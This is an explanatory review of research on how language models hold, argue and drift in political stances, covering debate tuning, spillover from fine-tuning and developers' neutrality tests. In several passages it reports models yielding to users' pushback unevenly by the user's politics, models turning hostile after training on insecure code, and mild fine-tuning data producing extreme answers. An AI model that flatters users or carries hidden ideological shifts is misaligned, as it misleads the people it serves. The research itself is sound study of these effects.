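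Carro and colleagues suggest that arguing against a belief resembles lying, which takes people more effort and can produce more elaborate stories. A simpler explanation is that the judge shared the debaters' leanings. When both sides wrote at the same time, Haiku chose the same side of a question in 84.5% of its verdicts on average, whichever model was defending it. If a judge picks one side 85% of the time and a debater also favours that side, the debater will win 85% of its debates when arguing its own view and 15% when arguing the other, even if its arguments are equally good for both sides. Carro and colleagues also conclude that the judge's leanings mattered a lot, and they used no human judges.

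If so, a developer who kept only the winning statements would discard most statements for the unpopular side. Winning also depended on speaking order. When debaters took turns, the judge favoured the second speaker in five of the six model pairings.

Letting models choose their side would not help either. When a model was given a description of a judge whose outlook conflicted with its default answer, it often chose to defend the judge's side. Without that description, it rarely switched from its default answer.

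### Disagreement that leaves positions alone

Current models drift much less when nobody assigns them a position. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026) put 50 opinion questions to groups of two or three models. Some groups were copies of GPT-5.6 Terra, some were three different GPT-5.6 models, and some were Terra with Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B and Thinking Machines' Inkling. Each model answered alone, then replied to the others after being told to be friendly, neutral or hostile.

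Tone strongly affected what the models wrote. They reported strong agreement with the previous message in 71% to 96% of friendly replies but only 10% to 19% of hostile ones. Even then, they tended to qualify their agreement, and reported strong disagreement in just 9 of 7,797 replies. Their answers to the original question hardly changed, and at the end of a debate, members still held their starting option in 92% to 97% of comparisons.

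The drift Taubenfeld and colleagues found doesn't necessarily contradict this. Their partisans started from positions assigned by a prompt and drifted toward the models' default answers, which is where Qian's debaters started. Qian's models are also much newer, and they picked from a short list of options, which hides small movements. An experiment that gave current models a minority position and then applied Qian's measurements would mostly settle whether these differences explain the different results.

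Qian tested assigned disagreement for a single turn by privately telling one member of a mixed pair to oppose the message it was answering, which it always did. The other member then disagreed in 76% of its replies, compared with 26% in the original debates, but changed its answer only slightly more often (7.7% versus 6.4%).

The opposition did affect how firmly Qwen stood by its reasons. Qian asked it to rate its earlier statement from 1 to 7 after reading either the opponent's reply or neutral filler of similar length. Qwen's rating averaged 6.76 after the filler and 5.54 after the forced opposition, while Inkling's barely moved. So an opponent can make some models less committed to their reasons without changing their answer. This could help debate tuning if the model replaces a weak argument with a better one, but it could also produce the hedging that debate tuning is meant to remove.

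Some of the change in a debate would happen without an opponent. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) gave GPT-4o difficult exam questions and recorded 2,436 cases in which it changed its answer after seeing other agents' answers. In 55% of these cases, it also changed its answer when it reconsidered the question alone. In only 39% did it keep its answer when reconsidering alone but switch to another agent's answer after seeing it. Opinions may behave differently from exam answers, but the result strengthens the case for including a control in which the model revises without an opponent, which the DEBATUNE experiment lacked.

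### Better essays, not more varied ones

*Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) did include such a control. One of its four tasks was writing argumentative essays. In standard debate, five copies of a model each wrote an essay, read the others' and revised their own twice, and then a copy of the same model picked the best. The researchers ran each method 15 times per prompt.

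They measured variety with the Vendi score, which estimates how many effectively different texts a set contains:

$$VS = \exp\Big(-\sum_i \lambda_i \ln \lambda_i\Big)$$

The $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of the matrix of similarities between the texts, divided by the number of texts. Two identical essays score 1 and two unrelated essays score 2. Two essays with a similarity of 0.8 have eigenvalues of 0.9 and 0.1 and score 1.38. The maximum for 15 essays is 15. The table shows the results for argumentative essays. A large model scored their quality.

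| Method | Qwen3-8B quality | Qwen3-8B variety | Gemma 3 12B quality | Gemma 3 12B variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model, one attempt | 73.7 | 1.52 | 82.1 | 1.71 |
| One model revising its own essay | 74.7 | 1.58 | 83.9 | 1.77 |
| Best of five essays, no debate | 74.2 | 1.54 | 82.4 | 1.72 |
| Standard debate | 80.6 | 1.47 | 84.9 | 1.68 |
| Modified debate | 82.8 | 2.24 | 85.1 | 1.92 |

Debate improved Qwen's essays far more than revision alone did, but the gap for Gemma was only one point. This is some evidence that reading other essays helps more than revision alone, at least for a weaker model. But the debaters didn't have to take opposite sides. Debate also used five agents, so part of the gain may come from having more candidates to choose from after revision.

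Nguyen and colleagues conclude that debate suppresses variety, but the evidence is thin for essays. Debate lowered the variety of essays by only 0.05 for Qwen and 0.03 for Gemma, no more than the variation between repeated measurements. The essays were already very similar before debate, as models' essays were in the comparisons with newspaper contributors' essays. The loss was clearer for scientific ideas, where Gemma's variety score fell from 2.69 to 2.44.

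The modified debate in the last row gives each agent a way of thinking, such as analytical or emotional, and repeats it in every round. Each agent also reads only the two responses least like its own. These changes raised variety considerably without lowering quality. But the similarity measure compares whole texts, so an emotional essay and an analytical one may count as different even when they give the same reasons.

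*The Deliberative Illusion* (2026) reports that agents can also lose both factual content and differences of viewpoint as they converge within a single discussion, which checking only the final answer would miss.

### How people behave in the same discussions

People's opinions also move when they talk to each other, so some convergence is realistic. *DEBATE*, a benchmark built by Chuang and colleagues, provides a standard for how much. Its current version has about 23,000 posts and chat messages from 2,788 people in 697 groups of four. Each person talked with each of the other three for four minutes. Chuang and colleagues then had models play the same participants, giving each model the person's demographic details, first post, and initial opinion with the reasons for it.

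The measure of convergence was the change in the standard deviation of opinions within each group, on a six-point scale. A more negative number means the group's opinions converged more.

| Debaters | Change in public posts | Change in private opinions |
|---|---|---|
| People | −0.08 | −0.10 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.18 | −0.34 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned on people's discussions | −0.11 | −0.06 |

In private opinions, untuned Llama converged more than three times as much as people did. The difference in public posts was within the margins of error. The untuned model responded too strongly to each partner's position and moved too many participants away from the ends of the scale. In one example, a participant distrusted mainstream news throughout because billionaires own it. The untuned model playing this person announced a "change of heart" and finished at the opposite end of the scale, while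 the fine-tuned model kept the person's view and the complaint about billionaires.

Fine-tuning on human discussions also reduced convergence in two other small models, including on topics absent from the training data. The tuned models were still not good stand-ins for individual people, and they predicted people's changes of opinion imperfectly. But this is the most encouraging result here for debate tuning, because the models learned to keep their positions from texts by people who had kept their own.

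Reading what others think doesn't move people much either. In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026), 391 people gave their views on universal basic income, penalty shootouts or weight-loss drugs, then read comments on the topic. On average they moved slightly towards more balanced positions, and the overall spread of opinion changed little.

### Giving way to a user

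A model defending a minority view may give way more easily to some users than to others when they push back. In *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates*, Elbouanani, Taleb and colleagues (2026) rebuilt 5,376 debates from Debate.org as conversations between one of the original debaters and a model, using four open models from the Qwen and Llama families. By the fifth turn, the models accepted arguments from left-wing users 39% of the time, from right-wing users 15.5% of the time and from radical right-wing users 3.3% of the time.

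Very few of these conversations lasted five turns, and left-wing users may have defended positions that the models already favoured. The researchers therefore ran nearly 150,000 more conversations with simulated users. In one set, users of every political outlook argued for both the progressive and the conservative side of each statement. For example, a left-wing user might oppose a tax increase by arguing that it burdens workers, and a right-wing user by arguing that the state is overreaching. The table shows how often the models had accepted the user's argument by the fifth turn.

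| Simulated user | Arguing the progressive side | Arguing the conservative side |
|---|---|---|
| Left-wing | 80.1% | 37.0% |
| Radical right-wing | 45.9% | 10.8% |

Whether models accepted an argument depended heavily on both the user's political side and the kind of reason given. After adjustment for other differences, models accepted left-wing users' arguments 13.6 percentage points more often than those of ordinary right-wing users. Some of this gap may be justified, since arguments from different outlooks may differ in quality as well as in values. Acceptance of conservative positions also rose with persistence, from 7.3% on the first turn to 26.7% on the fifth. A test of stance alone would miss the effect of reasons, a serious problem for people who support a popular policy for unpopular reasons.

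When both original debaters took part in the same conversation, the models chose the debater who had won the human vote in only 56.9% of cases. This is another reason not to let a model judge decide which side argued better.

The bias also depends on the training text. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on political articles from either Wikipedia or Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by xAI's Grok. Left-wing users had an advantage over right-wing users of 13.1 points after training on Wikipedia and −1.2 points after training on Grokipedia. For the larger Qwen3-32B, the figures were 8.6 and 0.1 points. Training a model on statements from a minority might likewise make it more receptive to that minority's reasons, although Li and colleagues did not test this.

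Training can also make a model harder to push around in general. Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Stimulate the Critical Thinking of LLMs via Debiasing Discussion*, had GPT-4 Turbo generate over 200,000 dialogues in which two agents propose different answers to a question, challenge each other and settle on a conclusion. They then trained four small models to predict the whole discussion:

$$L = -\log P(A \mid P, R) - \sum_{t=1}^{N-1} \log P(R_t \mid P, R_{<t})$$

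$P$ stands for the opening proposals, $R_t$ for the reply in round $t$, and $A$ for the final answer. The sum trains the model to reply to everything said so far, which DEBATUNE does not do. A second training stage rewarded the models for ending a discussion with the correct answer, rather than for giving responses that people rated as better.

In test discussions before training, the models agreed with users who were wrong just over half the time, almost as often as with users who were right. After training, they agreed with wrong users 11% of the time and right users 77% of the time, so a model can resist pressure without becoming stubborn.

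But every question had a correct answer, which was available to the agent that summarised each training discussion and was used to calculate the reward. To use this reward on a question such as mandatory organ donation, a developer would have to label one side as correct, and the resulting model would defend that side to everyone.

### What a debate for a minority view needs

Researchers often stage debates to reach agreement. Agents debating an exam question should converge if the answer they converge on is right, and Nguyen and colleagues' agents read one another's essays to produce a single good one. The simulated partisans had neither this goal nor a firm instruction to hold their ground, so their drift shows what happens when only a persona keeps a model to its position. DEBATUNE's debates are meant to sharpen both sides, and the evidence closest to that setup comes from Carro and colleagues'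 competing debaters and Qian's forced disagreement. Models readily argued their assigned sides in both, and the risks lie more in weak reasons and biased selection than in refusal.

A developer who wanted training texts for religious opponents of a mandatory organ donation law, for example, should therefore restate the debater's side in every turn. The closing prompt should ask for the strongest version of the case, not whether the debater's opinion has changed. The developer could then compare each closing statement with the opening one to detect any drift and to see whether more familiar reasons, such as cost or the weak evidence for such laws, had replaced the religious ones.

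The opponent needs information that the first debater lacks. In Qian's debates, members who conceded a point often changed their answer, but they seldom conceded, probably because they all had the same prompt and much the same knowledge. *When Debate Fails*, which tested models on strategic games, likewise found that copies of one model lack different perspectives and can reinforce each other's biases. Using a different model helps somewhat. Under hostile instructions, pairs from different developers disagreed in 44% of replies, compared with 12% for copies of one model, but their answers were no more likely to change. A better opponent would therefore probably work from objections written by supporters of the law, while the first debater would work from reasons given by religious opponents of the law.

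Religious opponents, rather than a model judge, should choose which statements to keep. If the model is meant to hold the view in conversation, these opponents would need to rate whole exchanges, including replies that concede a fair point. The people in *DEBATE* changed their views a little, so a model that never conceded anything would misrepresent them too.

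## Experiments that train a stance by other means

Debate tuning trains a model on statements that ChatGPT wrote. Other researchers have trained models on poll results, individual people's answers, lists of views and politicians' statements. Some of them also found that training on one subject changed a model's answers on others, which Li and colleagues did not look for.

### Fitting poll results

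Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, trained four open models to predict how groups of Americans answer polls. The training part of their dataset, SubPOP, has 3,229 multiple-choice questions from the Pew Research Center. For each question it gives the share of each of 22 groups, such as people living in the South, that chose each answer. The prompt names a group and a question, and training adjusts the probabilities that the model gives to the answer options so as to reduce

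$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{q,g}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_H(\cdot \mid q,g)\,\big\|\,p_\theta(\cdot \mid q,g)\big)\Big]$$

Here $p_H$ gives the share of group $g$ that chose each answer to question $q$, $p_\theta$ gives the model's corresponding shares, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over all question-group pairs. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which developers also use to penalize drift when they train on ratings.

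The order of the two distributions matters for minorities. In this order, the loss behaves as it does in pretraining and is infinite if the model never gives an answer that some of the group chose. If the distributions were swapped, a model that always gave the majority answer of a group split 60/40 would have a loss of only 0.51, a small penalty for dropping the minority's answer.

Suh and colleagues tested the models on OpinionQA, which covers topics missing from the training questions, and on 133 questions from the General Social Survey, which a different institution runs. The table gives the Wasserstein distance between the models' answers and people's, or how far the models' answers would have to move along the ordered options to match people's. The "prompted" rows show each model's best result from several prompting methods.

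| | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpinionQA, prompted | 0.173 | 0.170 | 0.153 | 0.138 |
| OpinionQA, fine-tuned | 0.106 | 0.102 | 0.096 | 0.094 |
| General Social Survey, prompted | 0.206 | 0.194 | 0.175 | 0.160 |
| General Social Survey, fine-tuned | 0.121 | 0.113 | 0.115 | 0.096 |

On OpinionQA, giving every option the same share produces a distance of 0.178 from the public's answers, so prompting Llama 2 7B to answer for a group helped very little. Suh and colleagues report that fine-tuning reduced the distance by 32% to 46%, although the distances they list for OpinionQA give 32% to 40%. A second sample of real people would be 0.031 away because of sampling noise, and even the best fine-tuned model was about three times as far from the public.

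The gains extended to groups that the training data left out. SubPOP's training questions have no breakdown by age, yet for the four age bands, fine-tuning closed an average of 45% of the gap between the prompted Llama 2 7B and the sampling floor, compared with 47% for the 22 groups in the training data.

A model could improve this much just by sounding more like Americans in general. To rule this out, Suh and colleagues compared each group's real answers with the model's predictions for other groups. People's answers differ more the further apart they are in education. The fine-tuned model reproduced this pattern across six levels of education, four of them absent from its training data, but the original model did not. The fine-tuned model was therefore using the group's name to predict its answers.

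More data would probably help, but slowly. A random quarter of the training data gave 72% to 78% of the full improvement, and the researchers estimate that Mistral 7B would need 25 times as much data to reach 0.07. They did not test groups defined by several traits at once, such as older Catholic women. The model also learns only the shares, not the reasons behind them.

### Learning from one person's answers at a time

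Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025), in *Spectrum Tuning*, used a much wider collection of human variation, with more than 40 sources and 90 tasks. It includes survey answers, people's preferences between chatbot replies, poems and random draws from known distributions. Each training example begins with a description of the source and continues with several answers from it in random order, and in about half of the collection's tasks the answers come from a single person. The loss counts only the answers:

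$$L = -\sum_{k=1}^{n} \log p_\theta(y_k \mid z, x_1, y_1, \ldots, x_{k-1}, y_{k-1}, x_k)$$

Here $z$ is the description, $x_k$ is a question and $y_k$ is the answer to it. (In a fifth of the examples the researchers drop the description, and the first answer then doesn't count.)

Suppose 20% of all people support mandatory organ donation, but 60% of people who support compulsory vaccination support it. If the donation question comes first, the model minimises its loss by predicting 20% support. If it follows an answer in favour of compulsory vaccination, the best prediction is 60%. Training therefore teaches the model to spread its predictions when it has little information about a person and to narrow them as it gets more. This is consistent with the earlier finding that people's own answers predict their opinions better than demographic labels do.

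Sorensen and colleagues trained the pretrained versions of Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and Llama 3.1 8B, then compared each result with the original pretrained model and the developer's own assistant. They measured calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. They sorted predictions into ten bands by confidence, took the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each band, and averaged the gaps, weighting each band by its number of predictions. A model that is 90% confident in answers that are right 60% of the time has an error of 0.3. The table gives the errors for predicting individual people's answers to the World Values Survey.

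| Version | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen3 14B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 0.015 | 0.020 | 0.012 |
| Developer's assistant | 0.223 | 0.191 | 0.024 |
| Spectrum-tuned | 0.006 | 0.017 | 0.005 |

The Gemma and Qwen assistants were worse calibrated than their pretrained versions on all five test sets. Llama's assistant was worse calibrated on this survey but better on the other four, so the effect seems to depend on how a developer does the post-training. The assistants lost little accuracy. Gemma's assistant predicted 40.4% of the survey answers correctly, compared with 42.1% for the pretrained model, but it was far too confident in its guesses, as one would expect if post-training turned 60/40 splits into near certainties. The comparison can't show which stage of post-training caused the overconfidence.

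On GlobalOpinionQA, the researchers used Jensen–Shannon divergence to measure the gap between the models' answer shares and each country's. Gemma's gap was 0.094 when pretrained, 0.270 as an assistant and 0.077 after Spectrum Tuning. Across seven datasets and three models, Spectrum Tuning beat the pretrained model in 10 of 21 comparisons, tied in 10 and lost in one. Most of its advantage over an ordinary assistant therefore comes from avoiding the effects of ordinary post-training, with a smaller gain from the new data.

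The tuned models did worse than ordinary assistants on general tests and often ignored instructions such as "In five words". They predicted people's written opinions no better than the pretrained models did. A pollster might well prefer such a model to an ordinary assistant, but someone who wants it to write a letter to parliament would not.

### Rewarding a wider range of views

A teacher who wants several views in one reply needs a model that lists them all. Fu and colleagues trained small models to do this with reinforcement learning, using 16,000 examples to teach the format first. Each response lists its perspectives and then summarises them. For every prompt, the training program samples several responses, scores each one, and makes those that beat the group's average more likely. The score is

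$$R = \alpha_{\text{cov}}\,r_{\text{cov}} + \alpha_{\text{uniq}}\,r_{\text{uniq}} + R_{\text{fmt}}$$

where $r_{\text{cov}}$ is the share of the reference views that the response covers, $r_{\text{uniq}}$ is the share of the response's own views that are distinct from one another, and $R_{\text{fmt}}$ is worth up to 0.2 for following the format. The first two weights are 1.5 and 0.3, though in training these rewards rise in steps. A similarity model pairs each listed view with at most one reference view. Without this rule several versions of the same point could each collect credit, and in the researchers' tests removing it lowered the main score on the easiest prompts from 54.6 to 39.4.

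When Fu and colleagues removed the reward for distinct views, the model padded its lists to raise coverage, and responses kept getting longer during training. But the formula doesn't penalise views that nobody holds. Suppose there are ten reference views, and a response lists eight views, of which seven are distinct and five match a reference. Ignoring the steps, its reward is 0.75 + 0.26 + 0.2, or 1.21. If it adds five distinct views that no one holds, its coverage stays the same and its share of distinct views rises from 7/8 to 12/13, so its reward rises to 1.23. The training therefore rewards what the earlier sections called coverage, but not validity.

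On the researchers' own test, which scores how well a response expresses the reference views, Qwen3-8B scored 27.3 when explicitly asked for several perspectives. After training, it scored 47.2 without being asked. OpenAI's much larger GPT-5.4 scored 39.2 when asked. However, the training and test references come from the same machine-written collection, so the trained model may have learned that collection's style.

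An adapted version of the benchmark by Poole-Dayan and colleagues, which has views from real Americans, is a harder test of this. The trained Qwen3-8B scored 0.428, compared with 0.337 for the untrained model with an explicit request and 0.441 for GPT-5.4 with a good prompt. Training brought the small model almost level with the large one, which is useful for anyone who has to run a small model, but this is not evidence that the large model needs the training.

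### Training on what partisans say

In *Probing the Subtle Ideological Manipulation of Large Language Models*, Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos (2025) collected 250,760 statements by 447 American politicians on 65 topics and divided the political spectrum into five positions, from progressive left to conservative right. For example, a progressive-left model should argue for an immediate ban on fossil fuels, while a left-wing one should allow for a transition over a decade.

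Party labels are too coarse to place politicians on this spectrum, so the researchers instead counted how often each member of Congress co-sponsored every other member's bills. They then applied singular value decomposition, a standard method for finding the main patterns in a table of numbers. The strongest pattern mostly reflects how active a member is, and the second usually corresponds to their position from left to right.

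Paschalides and colleagues then fine-tuned three small models, Phi-2, Mistral and Llama 3, in two stages, first towards the left or right in general and then towards one of the five positions, with a separate model for each position. They report that this training significantly improved the models' ability to express the positions and tell them apart, while explicit instructions to adopt a position added little.

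That seems to contradict the audit by Bućan and colleagues, in which a paragraph of instructions moved commercial models across most of an axis. But Paschalides and colleagues started from base models, which follow instructions poorly, and an instruction adds little once a model has learned the position. The data improve on ChatGPT's arguments only for some purposes, because they record what politicians say in public, and a party's voters may hold milder views or have other reasons for them.

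Keeping a separate model for each position also means no model has to switch sides. This is inconvenient for users, and it makes side effects harder for the developer to notice, because a model that has drifted right on every subject may look exactly like the conservative model the developer wanted.

### Training on one topic moves the others

In *How Susceptible are Large Language Models to Ideological Manipulation?*, Chen, He and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 write a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer to each of about 6,000 questions on six topics, without naming the leaning. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B and GPT-3.5 on a thousand answers from one side on a single topic, after filtering out questions that touched on the other five. GPT-4 then rated the models' answers on all six topics as left (−1), neutral (0) or right (1).

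Both models moved in the trained direction on most topics they had not trained on. GPT-3.5 became strongly right-leaning on science after training on right-leaning answers about race. Training on a hundred left-leaning answers about gender moved Llama 2's stance on immigration from near neutral to about −0.7, though a hundred right-leaning answers hardly moved it. Llama 2's answers also shifted substantially when the thousand partisan examples made up only about 2% of a larger, ordinary training set.

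These shifts are probably inflated, because the prompt for the test answers called for a response that "reflects a distinct political ideology", which encourages a model to pick a side. Their direction is more reliable, because Chen and colleagues found the same pattern with the Political Compass questionnaire.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models*, looked inside four small Llama and Qwen models for the cause. For each topic, they fine-tuned a left-leaning and a right-leaning version of the same model, ran both on the same text, and measured how differently each neuron responded:

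$$S_i = \sqrt{\frac{\sum \big(a_i^{\text{right}} - a_i^{\text{left}}\big)^2}{\text{number of tokens}}}$$

Here $a_i$ is the activation of neuron $i$, and the sum runs over all the tokens (short pieces of text) in the responses. For each topic, the researchers selected the roughly 5% of neurons with the largest differences. About 4.35% of each model's neurons were selected for all six topics, and about 0.65% were topic-specific. So nearly nine in ten of the neurons that changed most were the same for every topic.

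These shared neurons might have reflected tone or some other by-product of the training, so the researchers tested their effect by copying neuron activations from a right-leaning model into the original model while it generated text. Copying the shared neurons' activations moved its answers to the right on all the topics, while copying those of neurons specific to one topic moved its answers mainly on that topic.

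Their remedy, InhibitFT, freezes the shared neurons during fine-tuning. In Llama 3.1 8B, this reduced their measure of unwanted movement from an average of 0.63 to 0.42. It worked well after training on crime (0.85 to 0.43) but hardly at all after training on science (0.55 to 0.51). Freezing randomly chosen neurons did not help. Zhang and colleagues describe the improvement as about 20%, apparently referring to the drop of 0.21 points, which is about a third of the original movement.

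### Mild data, extreme answers

The partisan answers in those experiments were about politics. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, tested how little political content is needed to train a stance. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 200 economics questions with right-leaning, left-leaning or balanced answers in dry academic prose, all of which passed moderation. Another dataset had 100 questions about music. In its conservative-coded version, the answer to whether the speaker prefers country or hip-hop begins "Country every time."

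They then gave the models 85 prompts that probe for hard-right views and 85 that probe for hard-left ones. A model judge scored the answers from 0 (no extreme content) to 1 (fully extreme).

| Fine-tuning data | Right-wing prompts | Left-wing prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None (original GPT-4.1) | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| Economics, right-leaning | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| Economics, left-leaning | 0.17 | 0.37 |
| Economics, balanced | 0.28 | 0.22 |
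| Music, conservative-coded | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| Music, progressive-coded | 0.28 | 0.40 |

The music result is the most striking because those answers contain almost no political opinions. But the balanced economics data raised the right-wing score as much as the right-leaning data did, and the right-leaning data raised the left-wing score more than the right-wing score. Part of the increase is therefore unrelated to the data's political leaning. Fine-tuning may have made the models more likely to go along with leading prompts, and many of these prompts were leading.

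A smaller test avoids this problem. Graham and colleagues asked the models eight open questions, such as "What do you think about immigrants?", 20 times each. The original GPT-4.1 and the model trained on balanced economics gave no extreme answers. The model trained on right-leaning economics gave them 28% of the time, and the conservative-coded music model 51%. The rates were 1% for the left-leaning economics model and 6% for the progressive-coded music model.

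The drift also shows up in milder answers. When the researchers rated the models' lean on subjects such as criminal justice and the environment, the two partisan economics models had moved by almost the same amount in opposite directions (−0.19 for the right and +0.17 for the left). Even the balanced model ended up slightly to the right of the original. The right-trained models also favoured turning right at a fork in the road, which suggests that some of the effect is shallow word association.

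It is less clear how much an ordinary user would notice the effect. On OpinionQA's multiple-choice questions the models barely moved. Their partisan score went from 0.05 to 0.01 after right-leaning training and to 0.07 after left-leaning training. The effect was also smaller in Google's Gemma 3 12B. But it also occurs with data not built for an experiment. Practical business advice with a slight lean moved the models about three-quarters as far as the academic economics answers. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) found that training on support for sports teams also changed a model's political ratings, with no clear reason for the particular changes.

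Mixing in an equal amount of ordinary assistant data reduced the shifts, but unevenly. The right-leaning economics model still shifted significantly in 2 of 10 subject areas. The left-leaning model still shifted significantly in all 10, though by about half as much as before. Graham and colleagues also tried putting five training examples in the original model's prompt. This reproduced most of the change on economics questions but much less of the change on other subjects, so a developer who tests a dataset this way before training can miss the worst effects.

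### Naming the side in the prompt

In the spillover experiments, the training questions did not name a side, and the partisan answers all came from the same one. For each question $t$, such training raises

$$\log p_\theta(s_{\text{right}} \mid t)$$

where $s_{\text{right}}$ is a right-leaning answer. This is unconditional training, and it directly changes what a user gets without asking for a side. Debate tuning is conditional. Its objective never involves a prompt without a side, and it includes statements for both sides of every topic. A model could fit all of them perfectly and leave its default answers exactly where they were.

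The closest evidence on whether real models keep the two apart is about languages. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on short maths problems with half the answers in Spanish and half in French. On unrelated prompts, the model then used Spanish about 60% of the time and French about 40%. When the researchers put "You always speak in Spanish" before the Spanish examples only, the model reliably answered prompts without that instruction in French, so the Spanish training did not carry over to them.

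Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes a Spanish answer unsurprising, so training changes the model's general behaviour less. Models trained to write insecure code often become hostile in unrelated conversations, and a similar instruction, "You are a malicious, evil assistant", almost eliminated this when added to the training prompts. Instructions that did not describe the unwanted behaviour had no such effect.

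Another paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), describes how a trait learned under one prompt carries over to others. In simplified form,

$$\Delta T_{\text{other}} = k\,\Delta T_{\text{trained}}$$

where $\Delta T$ is the change in the trait under each prompt and $k$ is usually between 0 and 1. This has an awkward consequence for data that cover both sides. Chat models such as Vicuna start out worse at opposing a statement than at supporting it, so tuning has more to add on the opposing side. If it adds 18 percentage points there and 6 on the supporting side, and $k$ is 0.3, the model's default answers would shift about 0.3 × (18 − 6), or 3.6 points, towards opposing. This is only an illustration, and nobody has measured $k$ for political stances, but it means that equal numbers of texts for and against don't guarantee an unchanged default.

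### Which side effects debate tuning might share

A general drift to the left or right is the effect least likely to carry over to DEBATUNE, because its prompts name the side, its data include both sides, and its 630 topics are far more varied than a single set of economics questions. A developer who tuned a model only on statements by religious opponents of mandatory organ donation would lose the last two protections, and should at least name the group in every training prompt.

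A change of tone is more plausible because it would not cancel out. The supporting and opposing statements are both one-sided and persuasive, and both build on whatever argument the prompt supplies. Graham and colleagues found that tone alone can matter. They trained one model on accurate food-safety advice rewritten in the voice of a wellness magazine, and its score for pushing back when users described dangerous delusions fell from 0.74 to 0.58. A debate-tuned model might likewise become more inclined to elaborate on a user's bad argument than to question it.

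The stance could also spread to other topics within a conversation. Tan and colleagues found that a model trained with a protective instruction could still misbehave broadly if a later prompt said "You write insecure code". Similarly, a model told to argue against a carbon tax might go on to give conservative answers about immigration, even if training had not changed its answers when it isn't assigned a side. Some users would want that, since views on the two subjects often go together, but it would misrepresent someone who opposes the tax on left-wing grounds.

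Freezing neurons may not suit debate tuning. Zhang and colleagues froze the shared political neurons to stop a model from changing its general leaning, but a model that has to argue either side on request may need those neurons to switch sides. Freezing them could reduce stance control as well as spillover.

No published study has tested any of these possibilities on a debate-tuned model. The simplest test would ask the model the same questions before and after tuning, with no side in the prompt, and include some subjects missing from the 630 topics. Graham and colleagues' eight open questions would help detect extreme answers, and neutral writing requests from IssueBench would show whether ordinary essays had become more one-sided. Training a third version of the model on the same statements, with the side removed from the prompts, would show how much protection naming the side provides.

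## Deployed assistants and their effect on readers

People who want help with a controversial question will mostly use an ordinary assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude, not a debate-tuned model. Developers write their own rules for how these assistants should handle politics, and some now publish tests of how well the assistants follow those rules.

### What developers ask for

*Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes how Anthropic wants Claude to handle political topics. Claude should not volunteer political opinions, should prefer neutral terms to loaded ones, should try to present several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus, and should make the best case for most viewpoints when a user asks. Anthropic trains for this by rewarding responses that fit written character traits, and it repeats the rules in the system prompt of its own app.

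Anthropic's standard for how Claude makes someone else's case is the ideological Turing test, which for Claude means describing each side's views in ways that side would recognise and support. The economist Bryan Caplan named the test in 2011. In his version, someone answers questions as a believer in an opposing ideology would, and passes if real believers can't pick out the impostor.

This standard measures fidelity, but a model could meet it with a narrow account. An answer that gave only autonomy as a reason to oppose England's opt-out organ donation law would probably satisfy many of the health service staff who objected to the law, but it would leave out their other reasons.

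Reticence can also conflict with advocacy. One of the character traits rules out rhetoric that could "unduly alter people's political views", yet a good case for a viewpoint may change someone's mind. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, a statement of how the assistant should behave, settles only whether such writing is honest. It calls a persuasive essay written on request a "performative assertion", meaning that both parties know it isn't a direct statement of the writer's own views, so writing it is not lying. The constitution also treats deliberately vague answers given to avoid controversy as a breach of honesty. It argues for reticence on the grounds that Claude talks with so many people that nudging them towards its own views could affect society far more than one person doing the same.

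These rules cover Anthropic's own products. Businesses that build on Claude can configure it to reflect their own values, as long as they follow Anthropic's usage policy.

*Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a similar default for OpenAI's ChatGPT, which should be objective unless the user wants something else. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's rules for its models, also bars using them to manipulate people or erode participation in civic processes. *SpecEval* (2025) scored 16 models against their developers' published rules, using language models as judges. GPT-4.1 averaged 79% on OpenAI's rules but scored lower on avoiding political manipulation, while OpenAI's models did relatively well on presenting varied political opinions. These results may be connected, since a model that readily argues any side will also do so for someone who wants to manipulate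 people.

### Anthropic's paired-prompt test

Anthropic checks the policy by giving a model two requests on the same topic from opposing political positions, such as one about Democratic and one about Republican healthcare policies. The November 2025 version of the test has 1,350 pairs covering 150 topics and nine types of task, including persuasive essays, jokes and reviews of evidence. The model answers each request once, with no follow-up.

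Claude Sonnet 4.5 then grades the two answers, mainly on whether the tested model helped both sides with similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence. Three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would get a low score. The grader separately records whether the answers acknowledge opposing views and whether the model refused.

| Model | System prompt in the test | Even-handedness |
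|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | 97% |
| Grok 4 | Yes | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Yes | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Yes | 94% |
| GPT-5 | No | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Yes | 66% |

In *An update on our election safeguards* (2026), Anthropic reported 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, so Claude's scores had hardly changed by April 2026.

Anthropic designed this test, and one of its models did the grading. The results don't look rigged in Claude's favor, since two competitors scored higher than either Claude model. But Claude ran with a system prompt containing the even-handedness rules, while GPT-5 ran without one. Anthropic found that system prompts can change the scores appreciably, so GPT-5's 89% doesn't measure ChatGPT as people use it.

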